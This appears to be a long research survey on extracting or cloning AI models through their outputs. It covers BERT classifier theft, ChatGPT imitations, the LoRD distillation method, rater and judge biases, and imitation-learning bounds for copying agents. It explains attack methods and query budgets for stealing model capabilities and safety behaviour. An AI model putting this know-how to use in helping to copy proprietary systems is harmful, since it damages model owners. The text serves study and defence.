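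Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's answers usually outperformed the weaker model. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on the answers of a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half the performance gap between the two. A clone built on a strong enough public model can likewise beat the original. The recovered share then exceeds 100%, and the excess comes from the public model.

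BoolQ shows how much the baseline can matter. Always giving the more common answer would be right 62.1% of the time, and an attacker with BERT but no labelled examples could hardly do better, because the layer that gives the answer starts from random weights. The clone made with 9,427 queries recovered 34% of the gap between that baseline and the original's accuracy, and the one made with 471,350 queries recovered 76%. Dividing each clone's accuracy by the original's gives a more alarming 88% and 96%. Krishna and colleagues also trained another clone with a tenth as many queries as the first. It scored exactly 62.1%, so it recovered none of the gap, but its accuracy was still 82% of the original's.

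If an attacker already has labelled examples, the clone should be compared with a higher baseline, the accuracy the attacker could reach by training on those examples alone. BERT-large reached 81.9% on MNLI when Krishna and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the real dataset, about 39,000 examples. Their best clone trained only on the original's answers to Wikipedia text reached 79.7%, after nearly two million queries. An attacker who already had the 39,000 examples would have got a more accurate model by training on them than by training only on those answers.

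### What querying saves

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that this situation is common and that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat of extraction. An attack on task accuracy is worthwhile only if it costs less than building an equally good model. Leaving aside training costs, that requires

$$n_a(p_a+c_a) < n(p+c)$$

where the owner used $n$ examples, paid $p$ to label each and spent $c$ collecting it. The attacker sends $n_a$ queries, pays $p_a$ for each and spends $c_a$ on each input.

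Shafran and colleagues estimated that labelling 60,000 images for CIFAR-10 would cost $2,400, or 4 cents each, and treated the images as free because anyone can collect them online. One attack generates artificial images instead, but it sends 20 million queries, so it saves money only if a query costs less than 0.012 cents. At Amazon's 2016 price of 0.01 cents per query, the attack would cost $2,000, a small saving for an imperfect copy.

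An attacker with 3,000 suitable images would break even at 80 cents per query, by their calculation. That comparison assumes the clone is as good as the original. In their experiments, an attacker with twice that share of the data reached 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the original's 95.5%.

Those experiments gave attackers part of the original's training data without the labels and let them query the original for answers. Clones made with half the data scored 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on MNLI, where the original scored 83.6%. Shafran and colleagues then trained models on the same inputs with the true labels instead. These models learned at nearly the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy. They conclude that the original served as little more than a "labeling oracle", a source of labels. QANet's results on SQuAD fit this conclusion, since its scores were nearly identical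 with the true answers and with the original's answers.

The original's probabilities helped when the attacker had few relevant inputs. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data and a supply of random images, the clone reached 26.4% from labels alone and 47.2% from full probabilities. With 10% of the data, the difference was only about one point.

Shafran and colleagues also examined why unrelated queries work. They altered each original model so that it gave plausible but misleading answers when its confidence was low. Unrelated queries then helped much less, and in some cases the attackers would have done better without them. An attacker can therefore learn from irrelevant inputs only if the original's answers to them reflect how it treats relevant ones. One of the stricter settings cut the original's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 60.4%, and Shafran and colleagues do not propose the alteration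 as a defence.

A less damaging change has a similar effect. Krishna and colleagues attacked a version of the SQuAD model that could mark questions as unanswerable. It marked 97% of the random queries and 79% of the Wikipedia queries this way. The clones scored 48.8 and 64.3 respectively, compared with 80.4 for the original. An attacker could respond by discarding most of the unanswerable questions and sending more queries.

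Shafran and colleagues conclude from the altered models that an attacker cannot get by with both little data and few queries when unrelated inputs reveal little about the model. Such inputs often reveal more about ordinary text models. The SQuAD clone in the table came within 4.5 points of its original without any of the real questions and with no more queries than the original had training examples. Shafran and colleagues also found that nonsense and Wikipedia queries to the MNLI model remained useful after the alteration in some settings. They think this is because these queries share many common words with real sentences, whereas random images have little in common with photographs.

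The saving from querying depends on prices, so their finding about labels also doesn't imply that the saving is small. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a query to the MNLI model costs about a tenth of a cent. Suppose a human label costs 4 cents, as for the images. An attacker with 39,000 unlabelled sentence pairs from the right source would pay about $1,570 for human labels, or about $39 for labels from the original model. If the two sets of labels train equally good models, the attacker saves over 97% of the labelling bill, but still has to find the sentences. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the saving can be real where labels are expensive, as in medicine.

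### When the output is a written answer

Shafran and colleagues limit their finding to classification, so one could object that generated text gives an attacker much more than a label does. A choice among three labels carries at most 1.6 bits. A clone trained on a written answer learns to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, so a 200-token answer supplies 200 training targets. The answer may also set out the steps of a solution. Without the model, the attacker would have to pay someone to write such answers, which costs far more than paying someone to choose labels.

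A capable pretrained model would have produced many of the tokens in a written answer anyway, so it learns little from them. The no-access baseline is therefore as necessary for written answers as for labels.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *“Yes, My LoRD.” Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, report scores that can be used to estimate the share recovered. They used 16 to 64 queries per task to copy particular skills of GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, into Llama3-8B, a much smaller public model. They compared their own method, LoRD, with ordinary imitation, in which the clone learns to reproduce the original's replies.

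Companies usually finish training a chat model by rewarding replies that people prefer. LoRD copies the form of that training without the people. The attacker asks the original each question once and stores its reply, $y_M$. The clone then writes two replies of its own. Learning from $y_M$ also changes how likely the clone is to write each of them, and LoRD takes a larger rise in probability as a sign that a reply resembles the original's. That reply becomes the preferred one, $y^+$, and the other becomes the rejected one, $y^-$. If $y^+$ fails fixed thresholds, $y_M$ takes its place. Training on a prompt $x$ lowers the loss

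$$\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P(y^+\mid x)}+\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P(y_M\mid x)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability the clone gives to a reply and "clip" limits the size of the second term. Training thus makes both the preferred reply and the original's reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The clone can practise on many of its own replies without further queries. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Liang and colleagues report that LoRD reached its best level with about 87% fewer queries than ordinary imitation.

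| Task | Queries | Llama3-8B before | Ordinary imitation | LoRD | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gap recovered by LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 16 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 31.3 | 69% |
| German to English | 16 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 37.7 | 72% |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 25.2 | 66% |
| PIQA | 64 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.8 | 79% |
| Database queries (WikiSQL) | 64 | 8.1 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 75% |
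| Sentences from data (E2E NLG) | 64 | 8.9 | 19.9 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 111% |
| News summaries (CNN Daily Mail) | 64 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 10% |

*Scores from Liang and colleagues; the last column is calculated from them, with the untrained Llama3-8B as the baseline. PIQA scores are percentages of correct answers. The others are BLEU-4 scores out of 100, which reward sequences of up to four words that also occur in a reference answer.*

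The news summary results show why the calculation should include the baseline, which is the model's score before the attack. Liang and colleagues define fidelity as the clone's score divided by the original's. Both scores compare replies with reference answers, so the ratio measures the models' relative task performance, not their agreement. On BERTScore, the LoRD clone scored 84.3 and GPT-3.5-turbo 87.1, a ratio of 97%. But Llama3-8B had scored 84.2 before the attack, so the clone closed only about 3% of the gap to GPT-3.5-turbo.

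The higher percentages in the table probably overstate what access contributed. Training on sixteen sentences can show a model what kind of reply scores well, even though it cannot teach the model Czech. On WikiSQL, for example, Llama3-8B's replies had high recall but low precision by ROUGE-L before training (66 against 23), so they contained much of the right text among a lot of other text. After LoRD, both were about 57. An attacker could have trained the model to leave out the extra text with a few dozen handwritten examples. A fairer baseline would be Llama3-8B fine-tuned on 16 or 64 such examples, but Liang and colleagues compare their clones only with the untrained model.

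A gap remained on tasks that require more knowledge. The LoRD clone trailed GPT-3.5-turbo by 4.3 points on PIQA and by 5.6 to 6.9 BLEU points in translation, although Liang and colleagues put the shortfall on such tasks at up to 3 percentage points in their introduction. The clone's existing abilities also mattered. Liang and colleagues repeated the translation attack with different-sized models from one public family, and a clone with 30 billion parameters translated Russian less well than one with 1.3 billion translated German. They conclude that the attacker's model needs some grounding in a language before it can learn from the original how to translate that language. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, gave no usable measure, because GPT-3.5-turbo led the untrained Llama3-8B by only 2.3 points and ordinary imitation varied by 17 points between runs.

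Liang and colleagues also tried to copy alignment, the training that makes a model's replies safe and acceptable. They trained clones on replies to prompts from two safety datasets, then scored the clones' replies for toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic rating service. On DiaSafety, Llama3-8B's toxicity score fell from 14.2 to 8.3 with ordinary imitation and to 6.5 with LoRD. On SafeRLHF, it fell from 7.9 to 4.9 and 3.6 respectively, although LoRD left profanity and severe toxicity slightly higher than before. Jahan and Sun's medical clone became less safe after training only on harmless questions, so whether a clone keeps the original's caution may depend on which prompts the attacker sends. Perspective API rates offensive wording, so a polite reply can score low and still contain dangerous instructions. Liang and colleagues give no toxicity scores for the original, so their results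 don't show how much of its alignment the clones recovered.

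## Imitations of ChatGPT: human ratings against capability tests

In early 2023, developers built several chatbots by fine-tuning public language models on ChatGPT's answers. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations. People who compared the imitations' replies with ChatGPT's rated the imitations highly, but the imitations scored almost no better than their original models on standard tests of knowledge and skill.

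### Free training data

Gudibande and colleagues made two kinds of clone, starting from GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). The broad kind was meant to imitate ChatGPT on anything a user might ask. ChatGPT's users had already posted so many of its answers online that the researchers did not need to query it themselves, so OpenAI could not have detected this attack by watching for suspicious accounts. The researchers collected about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a published comparison of ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord channels. They trained on samples of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

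The narrow kind imitated ChatGPT only on Natural Questions, a task that involves answering questions with short facts of the sort found in Wikipedia. The researchers showed ChatGPT five question-answer pairs at a time, drawn from ten real ones, and asked it to write similar pairs until they had 6,000.

### Two verdicts on the same clones

About 70 crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared unlabelled replies from ChatGPT and a broad clone to the same prompt, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each of the 255 prompts received three ratings, and the majority decided the result. Raters judged the best clone's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better about 70% of the time. This figure counts ties in the clone's favour, so ChatGPT may still have won more often than it lost. The ratings also don't measure whether the replies agree, since a rater can like two contradictory replies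 equally.

More training data hardly changed the human ratings, but a larger base model raised them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

They then gave the clones Natural Questions, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). On all three, the broad clones scored no higher than the untuned base models, and sometimes lower, however much ChatGPT output they had trained on. Larger base models scored steadily higher.

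| Base model | Trained on | Natural Questions score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | nothing further | 17 | 0% |
| LLaMA 7B | broad ChatGPT data | 10 | −50% |
| LLaMA 7B | 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | nothing further | 20 | 0% |
| LLaMA 13B | broad ChatGPT data | 15 | −45% |
| LLaMA 13B | 6,000 targeted examples | 27 | 64% |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 100% |

*Scores from Gudibande and colleagues; the last column is the performance gap recovered, calculated from them with the untuned model as the baseline.*

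The three sets of results support different conclusions about how easily ChatGPT can be copied, even though ChatGPT and the LLaMA base models were the same throughout. The human ratings on their own would suggest that anyone can copy ChatGPT for the price of a fine-tuning run, using a small sample of its output. The chart of benchmark scores against training data would suggest that imitation adds nothing and an owner need not worry about it. The results for targeted examples would suggest that a few thousand well-chosen queries get an attacker much of the way to a copy.

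Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model helps far more than additional imitation data. This holds for the broad data, but not for the targeted examples on Natural Questions. Those examples added 5 points to the smaller LLaMA's score and 7 to the larger's, while moving from the smaller model to the larger without further training added only 3.

Some of that gain may come from the format of the answers, as it probably did for Liang and colleagues' clones. On Natural Questions, an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. The targeted examples had answers of a few words, whereas a clone trained on conversations may put the right name inside a full sentence and get no credit. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the broad clones' losses to a conflict between conversational training data and the tests. They, too, had no baseline fine-tuned on human-written answers.

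### Why manner is easier to copy than knowledge

The researchers compared the style of the broad clones' replies with ChatGPT's to find out what the clones had learned. They also compared two sets of ChatGPT's own replies to the same prompts to set an upper limit for the similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
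| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's reply | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with length of ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

*Results from Gudibande and colleagues. The middle columns give the amount of ChatGPT output in training.*

The clone had fully learned ChatGPT's authoritative tone from 20 million tokens, and with 150 million it used lists almost as predictably as ChatGPT. In one example, both models explained how one family of machine learning algorithms improves on another. Both replies opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct while the clone's was entirely wrong.

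Nearly every answer in the training data trains the clone in ChatGPT's tone and layout, but a particular fact may appear in one answer or in none. Gudibande and colleagues note that their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than the text used to train a base model, and they regard fine-tuning mainly as a way of teaching a model to bring out what it already knows. Fine-tuning can even do harm, because training on answers that contain facts the clone never learned rewards it for guessing confidently.

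The clones imitated ChatGPT's caution as well as its tone. With more imitation data, they declined more of the prompts in a toxicity test and produced less toxic text. The conversations they were trained on included ChatGPT's refusals, which the training data for Jahan and Sun's medical clone largely lacked.

### Raters who do not check facts

The crowd workers were poorly equipped to notice the clones' errors. Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming questions from the rating task because the workers could not judge them reliably. Such questions made up 8 of the 50 ShareGPT queries that the researchers sorted by hand. On the remaining prompts, workers needed time or expertise to find a factual error but could recognize a confident tone immediately.

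*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this weakness. One group of crowd workers scored replies for overall quality and another marked specific faults. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then had models write in either a cautious or an authoritative voice, and checked a sample of the replies themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in both voices, but missed more when the voice was authoritative. Almost all of the ChatGPT clones' replies had an authoritative tone, so the same effect probably raised the clones' ratings.

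A model can also have a skill that human ratings don't reflect. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant, then compared the assistants using benchmarks and blind votes. The longer reply won 72% of the decisive votes. The assistant with the best score on a 2026 mathematics competition got 66.7%, against 21.7% for the manufacturer's own version with its reasoning switched off. It still came eighth of ten in the votes, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. Its agent had trained it on long reasoning traces, and in 8.6% of its replies the hidden reasoning used up the space for an answer. Overall, though, benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, so the two do not always differ as much as they did in 2023.

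Adjusting a popularity rating for style does not turn it into a measure of capability. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from a comparison site run by the French government. Longer answers and answers with bold text tended to win more often, and adjusting for presentation moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better than the original. A longer answer may be more complete, in which case the adjustment removes some of the quality along with the bias.

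Human ratings depend on both the raters and the material. *SciArena* (2025) covers questions about scientific literature and puts all answers into a standard format with citations. Length affected its users' votes a little over half as much as reported for Chatbot Arena, a general comparison site, and users preferred citations that supported the claim they were attached to.

### Judges that favour familiar style

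Judge models are cheaper than human raters, but they have biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold type. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge would declare a tie in both tests.

| Judge model | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
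|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

*Results from Soumik: the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.*

Two people who compared 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A clone that has learned to write lists would therefore score higher with most of these judges without knowing anything new. The judges differed more on length, but *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that in spoken dialogues every judge model it tested preferred longer replies, by a wider margin than people did.

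A judge's preference for models trained on its own outputs matters more for measuring copying. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against one another. Their score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under that teacher and the rival teacher. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with another. At 24%, a student that wins half its comparisons on average would win about 62% when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other does. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and LLaMA, so the bias depends on the models.

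The teachers could not pick out their own students' answers much better than chance, although a small BERT classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When the researchers used another model to rewrite the answers without their distinctive style, the score for GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Controlling for length alone may not help much, because *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges' bias towards their own models and model families barely changed after such a correction.

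This bias is milder when GPT-4 judges the ChatGPT clones, because the judge and the original are different models from one family. Li and colleagues measured an average bias score of 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the teacher, and 2.8% when it came from an older series. When GPT-4 compares a clone directly with ChatGPT, both replies have the style it favors, so the bias may largely cancel out. The bias would matter more if GPT-4 compared the clone with its untuned base model, because some of the apparent improvement would come from GPT-4's bias toward the style the clone had learned.

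### What the benchmarks missed

The capability tests were incomplete too, because none of the three benchmarks directly measures whether a model follows instructions. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 and LLaMA often ignored what a user asked, and afterwards they stayed on task. This made the clones far more useful, but their scores stayed flat or fell. MMLU puts five worked examples before each question, which show even an untuned model what kind of answer to give.

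A model can also score badly on a test because of its formatting. In Huang and colleagues' study, one assistant scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because it left out the required last line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers. Anyone who measures a clone's knowledge this way has to check how many answers were marked wrong only because of their format.

### Better data and better students

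Gudibande and colleagues worked with the models and data of early 2023, so their clones may have failed for reasons that no longer apply. The largest base model had 13 billion weights and came from LLaMA's first generation. The training data was whatever ChatGPT's users had chosen to post. The clones learned only by imitating finished answers. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that better-chosen queries, or training that uses ChatGPT to rate the clone's answers, might have worked better. They also note that some test questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would exaggerate the gap between ChatGPT and the clones.

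Microsoft researchers gave the first reply the same year with Orca, a model they trained on longer explanations in which the original model set out how it reached an answer. These explanations give a clone intermediate steps to imitate as well as a conclusion, which should help with reasoning more than with facts missing from the clone's training data. Later distillation of reasoning, including the DeepSeek-R1 and s1 models, led to much larger gains in capability. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues wrote that distillation in general had produced copies that beat proprietary models on relevant benchmarks, often with little training data.

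The 2023 scores therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a current model's ability an attacker can copy. Gudibande and colleagues had already limited their claim to cases where the original model is far more capable than the attacker's base model. They expected that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's style without paying people to write training examples.

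Their finding about measurement doesn't depend on how good the clones were. The same training that earned high ratings from crowd workers lowered the Natural Questions score by 5 to 7 points, so people can prefer a model that has gained no knowledge or even lost some. If an owner reports that users like a clone as much as the original, the clone may be a serious commercial rival, but the owner still has to test its knowledge and skills separately, both on tasks that its training data covered and on tasks that it didn't.

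## Copying an agent: small errors over long tasks

The clones discussed so far gave one answer to each prompt, so a mistake in one answer didn't affect the next. An AI agent takes an action, such as running a search or a piece of code, then uses the result to choose the next action. It may do this hundreds of times in one task. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that outsiders have tried to copy their models' agent skills. A clone that makes a mistake early in a task may end up in a situation that the original would never have reached and that the clone's training data doesn't cover. It can therefore match the original on nearly every step and still fail most of its tasks.

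### Testing one step at a time

The theory of this problem comes from robotics, where researchers call the original the expert, usually a human driver or pilot. A state is all the information the agent has at a given moment. For a language-model agent, that means the task and the record of actions and results so far. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T$, and the horizon $T$ is the number of decisions in it. Behavioural cloning trains the clone to choose the original's action in each recorded state.

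The simplest test of such a clone uses fresh trajectories from the original. The evaluator shows the clone each recorded state in turn and checks whether it chooses the same action as the original. The per-step error, $e$, is the share of steps on which it chooses a different one. The clone's choices don't affect what it sees next, because the next state always comes from the original's run. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, points out that translation systems learn under the same artificial condition, known as teacher forcing. During training they predict each word from the correct words before it, but in use they predict it from the words they have already generated.

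### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much damage small errors can do once the clone acts on its own. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(M)$ and $J(M')$ be the expected total costs of the original and the clone over a run of $T$ steps. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the original at step $t$, in the states that the original reaches, and let $e$ be the average of $e_1, \dots, e_T$.

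Until its first disagreement, the clone sees exactly what the original would have seen. The chance that it has disagreed at least once by step $t$ is therefore at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$. After a disagreement it may be in states that nobody tested, so the argument assumes the worst, an extra cost of 1 at every step from then on. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is then also at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, and adding up all the steps gives

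$$J(M')-J(M)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}e_i\;\le\;T\sum_{i=1}^{T}e_i\;=\;T^2e$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the clone differs from the original only once in every ten recorded runs on average, but the extra cost can average up to 10 per run. Doubling $T$ to 200 quadruples that limit to 40.

This is a worst case, but some tasks reach it. In one of Sokolov's examples, the first action decides which of two branches the agent enters. Suppose the clone takes the wrong branch in 10% of 100-step runs and otherwise copies the original perfectly. Its agreement with the original, measured on the original's trajectories, is then 99.9%. The original never enters the wrong branch, so the clone has learned nothing about it and makes an error at every step there. One run in ten therefore has 100 errors, for an average of 10 errors per run, which is exactly $T^2e$.

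Another of his examples has no decisive step. A system labels a sequence of items that all have the same correct label, and it starts with the correct label for the first. At each step it repeats the previous label, except for a 1% chance of switching. Given the correct previous label, it is right 99% of the time. When it uses its own previous labels for 100 steps, it makes about 29 errors on average instead of one, because after a switch it repeats the wrong label until it switches back.

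### What 99% agreement leaves open

If a clone agrees with the original on 99% of steps, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it matches all 100 steps of a task is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. The assumption of independence matters a great deal. An average of one disagreement per 100-step run is compatible with almost any rate of complete matches:

| How the disagreements fall | Runs matched at every step |
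|---|---|
| Exactly one in every run | 0% |
| Independently | 37% |
| All of them in one run out of a hundred | 99% |

*Calculated for 100-step runs with 99% agreement per step.*

If the clone's errors cluster in a few difficult tasks, its overall success rate is higher than the calculation that assumes independent errors would predict. But if every task requires a kind of decision that the clone always gets wrong, it could fail every time.

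A clone's success rate can also differ from the share of tasks in which it matches the original at every step, because it can recover from some errors. A clone that searches with the wrong keywords can read the useless results, search again and still finish the task, but one that deletes the only copy of a file can't get it back. Suppose a clone has a 1% chance per step of leaving the original's path. Over 100 steps, it will be off the path for about 37 steps on average if it can never return, and about two if it has an even chance of returning at each later step.

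Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express this with a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over immediately afterwards. Let $e'$ be the clone's per-step error in the states that it reaches itself. Then

$$J(M')\;\le\;J(M)+u\,T\,e'$$

When the original can correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of the horizon. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) therefore suggests treating $T$ as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can keep causing trouble. So a 500-step task of short, separate jobs may be easier to copy than a 50-step task in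 which everything depends on the first decision.

A plain agreement score gives the harmless search and the deleted file the same weight. Bagnell describes a training method that instead scores each action by estimating how hard it would be for the original to recover from it. An evaluator could weight disagreements the same way, but would need to know what happens after each one, which the original's recorded runs don't show.

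### Asking the original about the clone's own mistakes

The formula with $e'$ suggests reducing errors by training the clone on the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues did this with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone first learns from the original's runs, as in ordinary behavioural cloning. Then the clone acts, and the original gives the action it would have taken in each state the clone reaches. These answers go into the training data but don't affect the run. The clone trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the researchers keep the version that does best in validation.

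One test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a human player as the original. The clone was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from the colours in a shrunken image of the screen. The track floated in space, and when a kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 steering examples.

Ordinary behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps. The human's laps were much alike and contained few examples of how to get back from the edge. By Bagnell's account, the clone fell off three or four times per lap. The version trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. A version trained with an earlier interactive method, which mixed policies from successive rounds at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

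Bagnell reports that the failing clone's error on recorded examples it had not trained on was close to its error on the training examples, so the usual check for a badly trained model showed no problem. The linear formula was also adequate for the job, since DAgger produced a good driver with the same kind of formula. The fault appeared only when the clone drove, so measuring agreement on recorded examples can miss it.

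The second game was Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs through a stage past enemies and gaps. The original was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of any move, while its clones saw only features of the screen. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its runs contained no examples of getting away from one at close range, and a clone trained on them often stood pressed against an obstacle until time ran out. With DAgger, the clone travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. Letting the planner make some of the moves in early rounds raised this to 3,030, possibly because the training data then contained fewer near-identical examples of a character standing still.

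In a third test, on handwritten words, DAgger made much less difference. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when training added the correct previous letter as a clue, and to 85.5% with DAgger, which used the classifier's own guesses as clues instead. Ross and colleagues note that earlier guesses affected only a small part of the input here, whereas in a game a wrong move changes the whole scene.

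### Interactive access changes the measured resistance

In the racing results, how well the human driver resisted copying depended greatly on the attacker's access. An attacker who could ask about any state could train a clone that never fell, using about 15,000 steering examples. An attacker who had only recordings of the driver's own laps could not do this with any amount of data the researchers tried. Both attackers copied the same driver, using the same type of clone and the same number of examples per lap.

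A language-model agent's state is mostly text, so an attacker can easily run the clone on a task, send the transcript to the original, and ask for the next action. This works best if the service accepts any conversation history, including actions the original never took. If the provider runs the agent on its own servers and returns only finished work, the attacker mainly gets trajectories that the original produced itself. Describing the clone's situation in a new prompt might still help, but the original could react differently to a description than to its own history.

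A provider that measures resistance to copying with logs of the original agent's successful runs is testing a weaker attacker than one who can query the original about states the clone reaches. If real customers can submit arbitrary histories, the test will probably overestimate the query budget an attacker needs. A test with interactive access has to count the extra queries about the clone's states as part of that budget.

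Owners can use the same procedure as a test. They can let the clone work through a set of tasks, ask the original what it would choose at each state, and compare how often the two agree with how often they agree on the original's own runs. Much lower agreement on the clone's runs would show that the clone copes badly with unfamiliar states. Owners would still need the clone's task success rate, because the clone and the original may prefer different but sensible ways of recovering from an error.

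### When the horizon drops out

People have often used the $T^2$ result to argue that recordings alone are a poor way to copy behaviour in long tasks. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, under certain conditions, the number of recorded runs an attacker needs does not depend on the horizon. The reasoning is short when the original always acts the same way in the same state.

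Suppose the attacker chooses among $K$ candidate policies, one of which behaves exactly like the original, and keeps one that matches every action in $n$ complete runs. A candidate that would disagree somewhere in a share $p$ of the original's runs has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of passing this test, which is at most $\exp(-pn)$. The chance that any such candidate among the $K$ passes is at most $K\exp(-pn)$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen clone disagrees anywhere at all in no more than a share

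$$p=\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}$$

of runs. With a million candidates, 1,000 recorded runs and $\delta = 1\%$, that is 1.8% of runs, whether each run has ten steps or 1,000. If the total payoff of a run can vary by at most $R$, the clone's expected loss is at most $Rp$.

The older bound still holds, but it takes the per-step error as given. This argument concerns how small that error becomes when the attacker learns from whole runs. A longer run gives the attacker more steps at which to detect a bad candidate, so the per-step error can shrink as the horizon grows.

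Three conditions have to hold. First, some policy available to the attacker must reproduce the original's behaviour, a condition called realizability. Second, the total payoff must stay within a fixed range, as it does when a task simply succeeds or fails. If every step has its own reward, $R$ grows with $T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. Third, the set of candidate policies must not become more complex as the horizon grows, which is plausible when the same network makes every decision. If the attacker trained a separate policy for each step, the number of candidates would multiply with every step and $\ln K$ would grow with $T$. With a reward at every step as well, the loss could again grow with $T^2$.

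Foster and colleagues prove their general result for training with logarithmic loss, which raises the probability of each recorded action and is the usual way to train a language model on text. The result covers originals that choose randomly among several actions, although the copy's error may then shrink more slowly as the attacker collects more runs. They also show that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the original during training cannot improve on this result in the worst case.

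The conditions for these results did not hold in the games, so the games do not contradict them. The Mario planner acted on information that was not on the screen, so a clone that saw only the screen could not have reproduced all its choices. A human driver's steering is also unlikely to follow a linear formula exactly. Bagnell had already called realizability, the assumption that the learner can represent the expert, far too strict in general. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that cannot represent the expert may be unable to stay on the expert's path, and proposes a different condition under which learning can avoid quadratic growth in errors.

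An attacker who copies a commercial agent into a much smaller model may be in the same position, especially if the original also has hidden instructions or private tools. The formula is also no guide to an actual budget, because counting every possible setting of a network with seven billion 16-bit weights would put $\ln K$ in the tens of billions, far more runs than anyone would collect. The result does show that a long horizon is not, on its own, evidence that an agent is hard to copy.

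### Distilling a language-model agent

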